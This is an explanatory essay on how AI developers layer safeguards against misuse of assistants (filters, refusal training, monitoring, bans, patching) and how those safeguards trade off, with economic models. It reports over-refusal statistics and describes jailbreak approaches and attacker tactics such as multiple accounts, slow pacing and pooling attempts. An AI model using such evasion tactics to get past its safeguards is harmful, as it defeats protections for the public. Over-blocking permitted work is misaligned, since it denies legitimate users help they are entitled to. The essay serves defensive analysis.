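# Preventing and Mitigating Misuse of AI Assistants: How Layered Safeguards Trade Off

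## The safeguards and what each is meant to do

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks such as writing code. The developer normally runs the underlying model on its own servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Most people want something harmless, but some want help with fraud, breaking into computer networks or weapons. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence.

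Some safeguards against misuse are preventive, lowering the chance that a misuser gets harmful help from the assistant, while others mitigate the damage once the assistant has given such help. AI companies often use "mitigation" for both. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its own strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify even training a model to refuse as a "deployment mitigation".

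In either case, the main concern is uplift, the harm an assistant adds to what misusers could do without it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's operations. Instructions that anyone can find in a library give almost no uplift, even if they look alarming in a chat.

### From the first request to harm in the world

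Suppose a thief wants to break into a company's payroll system and opens an account with an assistant to get help.

Account checks take place before a user types anything. A developer can ask for a login, a payment card or proof of identity, which banks call "know your customer". Anderljung and Hazell suggest comparing new users with lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. Checks can also widen access. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which security professionals and life-science organisations apply for models with fewer restrictions. Account checks don't stop the thief, because he has no record and asks for no special access.

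Refusal training is meant to stop an attacker who asks the model how to break into a network. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, reports that OpenAI cut that model's rule-breaking responses by 82%. But the model seldom knows who is asking. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a question about the best ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the staff who defend it.

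Filters are separate from the assistant and check the conversation while it is running. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An input filter checks the request and an output filter checks the answer. A typical classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives (harmless requests that the filter blocks or flags), while raising it produces more false negatives (harmful requests that the filter misses). Some developers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very innocent to pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a safety margin. The company made it wider for Claude Fable 5, released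 in June 2026, than for any of its earlier models.

A user whose request is blocked may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Clifford mentions two early examples: switching to another language, and presenting the request as part of a script for a play. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, which makes it far more dangerous because the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. When Anthropic invited outsiders to break a prototype filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail.

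If a jailbreak works and the user gets an answer, offline monitoring, the search of stored conversations for misuse, can still detect it. Monitoring has more evidence than a filter because it can compare many conversations and spot patterns in messages that look innocent individually. It also depends on keeping those conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a change that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as damaging to its relations with customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes monitoring as a means of detection and escalation, which reduces risk only if somebody acts on the signal in time.

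The most common action is a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure for violent threats. Automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. If they find a serious violation, they close all of the user's accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI investigates a smaller number of cases more deeply and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell from the figure whether it refers too many cases or too few.

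Banning a user doesn't stop other people from using the same jailbreak. Patching is meant to stop the jailbreak itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer does this. Staff collect jailbreaks caught by the output filter, posted online, or submitted by outsiders for a reward, and add them to the training data of both the assistant and its classifiers.

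If a patch would take too long, the developer can withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier which, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company maintains that the technique gave no real uplift, because older and weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its argument shows why a jailbreak can work without being dangerous.

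The developer does not control the last defences. The thief still has to break into a payroll system, and the owner may have fixed the flaw the thief was counting on.

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model itself. Once it publishes a model for download, users can often remove the filters by changing a few lines of code. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the refusal training of several of Meta's downloadable Llama models for under $200. The developer also can't ban someone from using a copy on their own computer.

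### Measures that do both jobs

Most of these safeguards turn out to do some of each kind of work.

| Safeguard | How it lowers the chance of harmful help | How it lowers the damage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Keep out or restrict risky users | Help to trace a user and make a ban hold |
| Refusal training | The model declines | Little effect |
| Input and output filters | Block the request or the answer | Leave a log for investigators |
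| Offline monitoring | Turns up jailbreaks to patch | Finds misuse that is under way |
| Bans | Stop the user's next attempt | End the current one |
| Reports to police | May deter others | Let police step in before an attack |
| Patching | Closes a jailbreak to later users | Cuts off those already using it |
| Withdrawal of the model | Removes the source of help | Interrupts work in progress |
| Defences in society | Little effect | Make the help less useful |

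A ban is meant to end the use of an account and prevent further misuse by the same person, but a Canadian case shows that it can be weaker at the second. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police. The ban ended the use of that account, but the same person had used a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public. O'Leary doesn't say when the person opened it. She writes that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral to the police and would now report the account it banned.

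A ban is therefore better at preventing the next attempt when it is hard for the user to come back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives this as a reason for identity checks, which keep a banned user from simply registering with a new email address. A ban can also help prevent misuse by other people if the developer learns from the case. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic closed the accounts and used its investigators' findings in its safeguards, but conceded that it could not show that the scientists meant any harm.

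A fallback prevents and mitigates misuse in a single step. The system sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a biology question that triggers Fable 5's classifier goes to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology and so can give a malicious user less help. The fallback prevents the stronger model from answering. If the weaker model replies, a misuser may still get some help, but only as much as that model can provide.

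A fallback can make the response to a harmful request less helpful without blocking it, so counting blocked and unblocked requests doesn't capture its effect well. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* proposes grading each response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). On that scale, a fallback lowers the score for a harmful request from near 1, and its success depends on how far the score falls.

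### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

The practice of sorting safeguards by when they act owes much to Anderljung and Hazell, who call the path from intention to harm the Misuse Chain. An actor first needs both AI and non-AI capabilities, such as a model that can design a toxin and the chemicals to make it. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when people see a faked image. Afterwards, society can respond by punishing the culprit, compensating victims or changing its rules. Interventions can therefore modify capabilities, mitigate harm or respond to it.

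Their categories don't quite match the distinction between prevention and mitigation. They treat a ban as a restriction on who has access to a capability, although the developer imposes it only after seeing signs of misuse. They also describe measures that leave misuse possible but make later steps more effective. If a developer can trace a text to the user who generated it, people can still write fraudulent emails, but the police can find the sender more easily, and other senders may be deterred.

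Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and estimate it as the product of two ratios:

$$\text{Value Ratio}=\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio}=\frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{average effect on a caught use}}$$

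Multiplying the ratios gives the harm avoided per unit of benefit lost. One passage in the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the equation, in which a higher number is better, fits the rest of the argument.

Suppose there is one misuse for every 100,000 ordinary uses, and each misuse does 20,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.2. A filter that catches 90% of misuses and 2% of ordinary uses, and completely blocks whatever it catches, has a Targetedness Ratio of 45. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, so the filter prevents nine units of harm for each unit of benefit it destroys.

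If the block is replaced with a fallback that withholds 80% of the help caught misusers wanted and 40% of the help caught harmless users wanted, the product doubles to 18. But the harm avoided falls from 18,000 units to 14,400, and the net gain falls from 16,000 to 13,600. Because a better ratio can go with a worse result, the ratio is more useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth having at all than for choosing between two versions of it.

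Anderljung and Hazell expect interventions late in the chain to be better targeted, because whoever intervenes then knows more about what the user generated and perhaps what they did with it. They would restrict capabilities where later measures aren't enough, where the potential harm is large, or where the restriction barely affects legitimate use.

### Why developers use several layers

Developers need more than one of these safeguards because none has worked every time. Clifford notes that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. Filters have improved a great deal since then, but they have not stopped every jailbreak. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

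Developers pay testers, called red teams, to attack their systems and find such gaps before criminals do. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than any hired tester, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

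Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but wrote that someone probably would eventually, and that it suspected no developer could currently make a model completely resistant. Anthropic has an interest in lowering expectations, but others with no product to defend have reached much the same view. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes all current techniques for managing AI risk as flawed and predicts that layering them will give much stronger protection.

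Security engineers call this defence in depth. In Anthropic's version, the filters are meant to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and monitoring is meant to quickly detect and shut down the attacks that still succeed.

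## When the two kinds of safeguard replace each other and when they need each other

Every extra layer costs money and gets in the way of some harmless users, so a developer with a good filter needs to know how much a faster ban or patch would add. Sometimes it adds far less than it would without the filter. In other cases, the filter and the ban are each almost useless without the other. Which case applies depends largely on how many answers a misuser needs and how often he can try again.

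### Expected harm as a product

The simplest model multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm}=\text{attempts}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

Prevention lowers the chance that a misuse attempt succeeds, and mitigation lowers the damage each success does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that misusers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and that each success does $50 million of damage. Expected harm is then $500 million a year.

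Suppose ten attempts at misuse would succeed each year, and each would do $50 million of damage. A filter that stops 90% of these leaves one success a year. Mitigation that removes 80% of the damage leaves all ten, but each does only $10 million of damage.

| | No mitigation | With mitigation | Saving from mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $500M | $100M | $400M |
| With filter | $50M | $10M | $40M |
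| Saving from the filter | $450M | $90M | |

The filter saves $450 million on its own but only $90 million once mitigation is in place, because mitigation cuts the damage from each attack to a fifth. Mitigation also saves less if the filter is already in place. The two safeguards are therefore substitutes, meaning that more of one lowers the benefit of adding to the other.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let $H_0$ be the harm without safeguards, $f$ the share of successes that the filter stops and $m$ the share of damage that mitigation removes. The remaining harm is

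$$H=H_0(1-f)(1-m)$$

Improving the filter by one percentage point saves $H_0(1-m)/100$, which is $5 million without mitigation and $1 million with it. Economists test for this with a cross-derivative, which measures how the benefit of a little more of one thing changes as the other increases. The benefit here is the harm avoided, $B=H_0-H$, and

$$\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial f\,\partial m}=-H_0$$

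If the result is negative, the two safeguards are substitutes. If it is positive, they are complements, and if it is zero, neither affects the value of the other. For a safeguard that a developer either has or lacks, we only need to compare what it saves alone with what it saves alongside the other. In this case, it saves $450 million alone and $90 million alongside the other.

Whether the safeguards appear to interact depends on the scale, though. The filter removes 90% of the harm in both columns of the table, so the safeguards appear independent in percentage terms. Dollars are the better scale for deciding what to buy. If the filter cost $100 million a year, it would be an excellent purchase for a developer without mitigation and a slightly bad one for a developer with it.

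The multiplication also assumes that the misusers the filter stops would do as much damage, on average, as those it misses. Suppose nine of the ten successes come from amateurs, who do $20 million of damage each, and the tenth from an expert who does $320 million. The total is still $500 million. If the filter stops the nine amateurs and misses the expert, it prevents 90% of the successes but only 36% of the damage. Adding mitigation to the filter then prevents another $256 million of damage, instead of $40 million. Mitigation alone would prevent $400 million, so the safeguards are still substitutes, but much weaker ones.

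The number of attempts may change as well. Unlike a flood barrier, which doesn't affect how often floods occur, a filter may discourage people from attempting misuse. A filter that does so is more valuable than it appears in the model.

### A limit on harm can require both

A developer may need both safeguards even when they are substitutes, meaning that each makes the other less valuable. Suppose the developer will accept at most $20 million of expected harm a year. The filter alone leaves $50 million and mitigation alone leaves $100 million, so neither is enough. Together they leave $10 million, which is within the limit.

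One safeguard can reduce how much of the other the developer needs. Cutting the harm from $500 million to $20 million means leaving no more than 4% of it. A filter alone would have to stop 96% of the misuse attempts that would otherwise succeed, but only 80% if mitigation already removes 80% of the damage from the rest.

Someone who cares only whether the system passes could reasonably call the same safeguards complements, because the filter alone isn't enough to pass but makes the difference between failing and passing once mitigation is in place. The label for the same safeguards can therefore depend on whether we measure harm in dollars or the pass-or-fail result. Below, "substitutes" and "complements" refer to the harm avoided unless stated otherwise.

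### What Ehrlich and Becker found

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew much the same distinction in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They called lowering the chance of a loss self-protection and lowering its size self-insurance. Their example of self-protection, cited in Peter's survey *The economics of self-protection* (2024), is a burglar alarm, which makes a theft less likely. A safe would be self-insurance, because it limits what the burglar can take. A filter corresponds to the alarm and a quick response to the safe, although most of the losses from AI misuse fall on people other than the developer.

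Ehrlich and Becker's best-known results concern a third tool, market insurance, where a company pays out after a loss in return for a premium. They found that:

- market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so a higher premium leads people to do more to limit the size of a loss;
- market insurance and self-protection can be complements or substitutes, so a higher premium may lead people to do less to prevent the loss.

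Prevention and mitigation correspond to self-protection and self-insurance, and neither result is about that pair. A reader who remembers only that Ehrlich and Becker found protection and insurance to be complements could easily misapply the second result to filters and bans.

Market insurance and self-insurance do the same job because both cost money when nothing goes wrong and leave the person better off when something does. Self-protection is different because it leaves the size of the loss unchanged. According to Ehrlich and Becker, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, insurance discourages self-protection because an insured person has less to lose, but also encourages it if the insurer charges careful customers less.

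The second effect outweighs the first in a variation on one of the examples in Peter's survey. A person has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. They can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. They end up with 135 on average whether or not they pay.

If the price of protection falls to 29, a fully insured person whose premium equals the expected loss buys it, because they pay 64 with protection (a premium of 35 plus 29) and 65 without it. An uninsured person risks paying for protection and suffering the loss anyway, which would leave them with 71 instead of 100. They refuse if their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model caution. Insurance has therefore made protection more attractive. If the insurer charged 65 whether or not the customer bought protection, the insured person would refuse too.

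So the complementarity depends on an insurer that takes over the loss and charges a lower premium when the risk falls. A team that bans misusers quickly reduces the damage, but it doesn't take over the loss or charge a premium.

Economists have also qualified both results. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) tested them under a theory in which people distort probabilities rather than valuing each extra dollar less. According to Peter, self-protection and market insurance could still be either substitutes or complements under that theory. *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach* (Ceci and Cretarola, 2025) describes another analysis that used different measures of risk. In that analysis, a higher premium never reduced self-protection, so it did not show the two to be complements.

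Even the more robust result has an exception. Bourgeon and Picard show that self-insurance and market insurance can be complements when losses vary in size, if self-insurance does little to reduce the large ones and insurance is expensive. This exception is relevant to AI misuse, where a measure that contains ordinary fraud may do nothing about a rare catastrophe.

### Later work on the pair itself

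Economists who study self-protection and self-insurance together mostly find what the product model predicts. In *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, Heinzel and Peter (2021) model a person whose income is fixed today and uncertain tomorrow, and who may also suffer a loss tomorrow. The person can use today's money to save, to make the loss less likely or to make it smaller. Using one option leaves less money for the others and also reduces how much they can still achieve.

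In Heinzel and Peter's numerical examples, these substitution effects can be large enough to reverse the expected response. When future income becomes riskier, a cautious person may spend less on self-protection, because saving and self-insurance already offset much of the risk. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to a developer, which isn't a household spreading its consumption over a lifetime, but a developer's safeguards also compete for one budget.

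Whoever controls the budget may divide it badly. Ihori and McGuire studied countries, which usually can't buy insurance against war or other national disasters, and found a tendency to misallocate effort between self-protection and self-insurance when both were available. The problem can also arise when different parties make the decisions. *State and self investments in health* (Fichera and Sutton, 2010) shows that better medical care from the state can either reduce or increase people's own efforts to limit the harm to their health, and applies the model to patients with heart disease deciding whether to stop smoking. Banks, hospitals and software companies likewise do part of the work of mitigating AI misuse, and their precautions may change with what they expect from developers.

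*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) most closely matches the developer's problem and leaves out market insurance. In it, a "risk holder" faces a single possible loss and can pay to reduce its probability, its size or both. In Chong's cyber risk example, firewalls and phishing training reduce the probability of a loss, while backups and incident response reduce its size. The best combination depends on how the risk holder measures the remaining risk and on how the costs interact.

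Value-at-Risk is a common measure in finance. At a 95% confidence level, it is roughly the loss that the risk holder will not exceed in 95% of cases. If a $50 million loss has an 8% probability, Value-at-Risk is $50 million. Once the probability falls to 5%, Value-at-Risk drops to zero, however large the loss would be. Chong proves that a risk holder who uses this measure never needs to reduce both the probability and the size of a loss. They should do nothing, reduce the probability exactly to the 5% threshold, or reduce only the size.

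Both kinds of safeguard counted toward meeting the $20 million limit. But if a developer promises to keep the yearly chance of a serious incident below 5%, making the incident less serious doesn't count toward meeting that target. The wording of a safety target can therefore determine which safeguards a developer builds.

Chong's other measure, Tail Value-at-Risk, is the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. If a $50 million loss has a probability of 1%, it fills a fifth of those worst cases, so the average is $10 million. More generally, with a probability $p$, a loss of size $l$ and a confidence level $\alpha$, the measure equals

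$$\frac{p\,l}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{when } p\le 1-\alpha$$

This is expected harm again, multiplied by a constant. The size of the loss now matters even when the loss is unlikely, and the best strategy can combine both kinds of risk reduction. Because $p$ is multiplied by $l$, reducing one still makes reducing the other less valuable.

Costs can push in the other direction. Chong calls the activities substitutes in cost if they compete for the same staff or budget, so that doing more of one makes the other more expensive. They are complements in cost if they share equipment or information. If $c_{xy}$ measures how much an extra unit of one activity raises the marginal cost of the other, the overall interaction is

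$$c_{xy}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

When this expression is positive, the two kinds of safeguard are substitutes. They are complements only if cost sharing makes $c_{xy}$ negative enough to outweigh the second term, which is 20 at a confidence level of 95% and 100 at 99%. This becomes harder as the risk holder focuses more on extreme cases.

Suppose that in the earlier example, mitigation costs $50 million a year, including $30 million for a system that stores and searches conversations. With the filter in place, mitigation saves only $40 million, so it isn't worth buying. If the filter already needs the storage system, mitigation adds $20 million in costs and becomes worthwhile. The two safeguards still replace each other, though, because adding mitigation reduces the filter's saving by $360 million, far more than the $30 million in shared costs.

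Ceci and Cretarola let both kinds of effort vary over time, so that the risk holder can respond as the danger rises or falls. Self-protection multiplies the rate of losses by a factor between zero and one, and self-insurance multiplies the size of each loss by another such factor. Their model covers many more patterns of risk than Chong's, including losses that make further losses more likely. But in their model each loss does its damage as soon as it occurs. In AI misuse, the harm may come weeks after a harmful answer, and a misuser may need many answers before he can cause any harm.

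### When the misuser needs many answers

Suppose a misuser needs 40 harmful answers to complete a plan, and the plan does no damage until he has all of them. A filter makes most of his requests fail, which cuts the answers he gets from 20 a day to two. The developer takes seven days to find him and cut him off for good. These figures are also illustrative.

Neither safeguard alone stops the misuser. With only the filter, he finishes on day 20. With only the response, he finishes on day 2, five days before the developer bans him. With both, he has only 14 answers when the ban comes, and his plan fails.

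The filter's saving is zero without the response and the whole harm with it, so the two are complements. The filter doesn't have to stop the misuser. It only has to slow him down enough for the response to arrive in time. In symbols, the developer wins if

$$rT<K$$

where $r$ is the number of harmful answers he gets per day, $T$ the response time in days and $K$ the number of answers he needs. The filter reduces $r$ from 20 to 2, which increases the time available for the response from two days to 20.

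The two are complements only within a certain range. A much slower response makes the filter useless, and a much faster one makes it unnecessary:

| Response time | Answers without the filter | Answers with the filter | What the filter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 40, by day 2 | 40, by day 20 | Only a delay |
| 7 days | 40, by day 2 | 14 | Prevents the harm |
| 1 day | 20 | 2 | Nothing, because the plan already fails |

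Cutting the response time from 25 days to seven makes the filter valuable, but cutting it further to one day makes the filter redundant. Whether the filter and the response are complements can therefore change as either improves, so a developer can't settle the question permanently.

The result depends on the threshold of 40 answers. A fraudster who uses every answer to write another scam message has no such threshold, because he never has enough. Over 30 days he gets 600 answers without safeguards, 60 with the filter, 140 with the response and 14 with both. The filter prevents 540 messages alone but only 126 alongside the response. The safeguards are as strong as before, but they are now substitutes because each answer does harm by itself.

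The result also doesn't hold for a plan that needs only one answer. Even with the filter, the misuser gets an answer about every 12 hours, so a response that takes a week comes far too late. Stopping such a plan depends almost entirely on prevention, unless someone can interrupt it after he has the answer.

Extra accounts also weaken a ban. If the misuser opens a new account as soon as he loses the old one, he keeps his 14 answers and finishes on day 20, as if the developer had never banned him. If he runs three accounts at once and nobody connects them, he gets six answers a day and has 42 by day 7.

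An attacker can adapt in less obvious ways, too. He might find most of the information elsewhere and need only 12 answers from the assistant, which he can get in six days despite the filter. He might also ask slowly enough to escape notice. At one answer a day he needs 40 days, but he still succeeds if the slower pace delays the developer's response beyond that. And if the developer bans him after 14 answers, those answers may still help him if he continues with another company's assistant.

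### When the misuser can keep trying

Small chances add up over repeated attempts. Peter illustrates this with burglary. An American home had about a 0.986% chance of being burgled in 2017, but at that rate the chance over 15 years is 13.81%, if each year is independent. The risk can build up much faster for a filter, because someone trying to get past it can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

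Suppose a filter lets through 1% of harmful requests and each try is independent, so that a failure tells the misuser nothing and leaves his next chance unchanged. The probability that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and each try is independent, a misuser who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one request through.

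Now suppose that the developer bans an account after 20 blocked tries and that the misuser can't replace it. He gets at most 20 tries, and his chance of success falls to 18%. Without the filter, the ban would achieve nothing, because he would succeed on his first try and never trigger it. The filter reduces his chance of success by five percentage points without the ban (from 100% to 95%) and by 82 points with it (from 100% to 18%), so the two safeguards are strong complements.

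The ban is acting as prevention here, because it comes before he has received any harmful help. Economists know this case as well. Peter notes that different kinds of self-protection can be substitutes or complements, depending on the cross-derivative of the probability of loss. The quality of the filter decides which of the two applies to a ban:

| Share of tries the filter lets through | Success within 300 tries | Success within 20 tries | Reduction from the ban |
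|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
| 1% | 95% | 18% | 77 points |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2% | 24 points |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.2% | 2.8 points |

The ban adds the most protection when the filter is moderately strong. If the filter is weak, most misusers succeed before they are banned, and if it is very strong, few would succeed even in 300 tries without a ban. Cutting the share of attempts that get past the filter from 10% to 1% makes the ban far more valuable, but cutting it further makes the ban less valuable again.

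These figures depend heavily on the misuser having only one account. With five accounts he gets 100 tries and a 63% chance of success, and with 15 he is back to 300 tries and 95%. On average he needs about five and a half accounts to succeed. How well the ban works therefore depends on how hard identity checks make it to get new accounts.

Independence is also a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. A filter that reliably recognises a certain kind of request may block the three-hundredth version as well as the first, so retrying helps less than the formula implies. But a misuser who learns from each refusal improves his chances with each attempt. He may also practise on a model on his own computer, where nobody counts his failures, and arrive with a jailbreak that works on the first try.

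Misusers can also pool their attempts. If ten people with one account each share everything they learn, they have 200 tries between them and an 87% chance that at least one gets through. If that person has found a universal jailbreak, the developer has to patch it before the other nine use it to get what they need.

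## Setting the filters that block requests and answers

A ban is far more useful when the filter lets through 1% of harmful requests than when it lets through 10%. How many get through depends on what part of the conversation the filter checks, how suspicious a text must be before the filter blocks it, and how much computing power the filter can use. The developer also has to decide what a blocked user gets instead of an answer. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of its filters, though it was testing its own product both times.

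### Checking the request, the answer or both

The first generation, Constitutional Classifiers, dates from January 2025. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which topics to allow and which to restrict. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and the developer trains the classifiers on these examples. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

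An input filter can stop a conversation before the model produces anything, but it has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain. An output filter can check the answer itself, but users expect the answer to appear word by word, and the system can't take back what it has already shown. Anthropic therefore trained its output filter to estimate, after each token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The answer stops as soon as the estimate exceeds the threshold. In one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had fired, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

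Anthropic also measured what each layer contributed, using a tenth of the prompts that its testers had written. Without any safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%. The starting figure is probably so low because many testers had reworded their questions until little harm remained in them. The output filter stopped three quarters of the harmful answers that remained after the input filter, although this lowered the overall rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

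In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week. By its count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The filters held for five days. Then four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had two advantages that a real misuser lacks. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

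Further testing exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. Some answers look harmless without the request, and some requests look harmless until the model begins to answer. For the second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), Anthropic replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks the answer in batches, always together with the request. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions in at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power, because a larger model had to check every answer.

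### Where to draw the line

When Anthropic set its filter thresholds in 2025, it first limited false positives. On conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT, the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer exchanges and refuse at most 5% of single questions. A similar limit applied to OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Anthropic then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits.

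The limits matter because a filter can be very hard to beat and still refuse too many ordinary requests to be useful. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of testing refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version for the same fields refused 1.74%. The version for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points of refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic.

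When harmful requests are rare, nearly all the requests a filter blocks can be harmless, even if its refusal rate is low. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, ten million requests include 100 harmful ones. A filter that refuses 0.38% of the ten million blocks 38,000 requests. Even if it catches all 100 harmful ones, the other 37,900 are false positives.

This can still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $L$ the harm from answering a harmful request and $b$ the benefit of answering a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm if

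$$pL>(1-p)\,b$$

If a misuse does 20,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 20,001 chance of being harmful. The developer would then block even a request that is 99.99% likely to be innocent. If the harm is only 20 times the benefit, as it might be for a clumsy scam, the threshold rises to 1 in 21, or about 5%. This is why developers should have a safety margin and make it wider in some fields than in others. No classifier produces reliable probabilities as small as 1 in 20,001, so a developer can use the rule to decide roughly how cautious to be but not to calculate a threshold.

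#### Fable 5's cyber filter

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the same thing.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | The filter should block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | The filter should block it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
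| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | The filter allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | The filter should allow it, and any blocks are probably false positives |

The safety margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth.

Security professionals do the work in the second category every day, but the text of a request can't show whether the person asking has permission. A better classifier won't solve this problem, so Anthropic is looking to verified access instead.

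The line between the second and third categories also depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a type of software flaw, its help gives attackers a real advantage. Once several widely available models can find the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 from finding them mostly hurts the people who would have fixed them. The developer therefore has to keep adjusting the line as other models improve, even if its own model stays the same.

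The margin also helps when an attacker gets only slightly past the filter, because the attacker may succeed only with requests that the filter was blocking out of caution. Anthropic says the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 was of this kind. A wide margin therefore makes many successful jailbreaks harmless, but it also makes the number of reported jailbreaks a poor measure of how much danger gets through. This argument depends on the developer having correctly judged where the danger begins.

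#### The biology filter, before and after August

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it initially set the margin in biology wide enough to block almost all requests. Its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology.

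Those who did have an interest noticed at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were.

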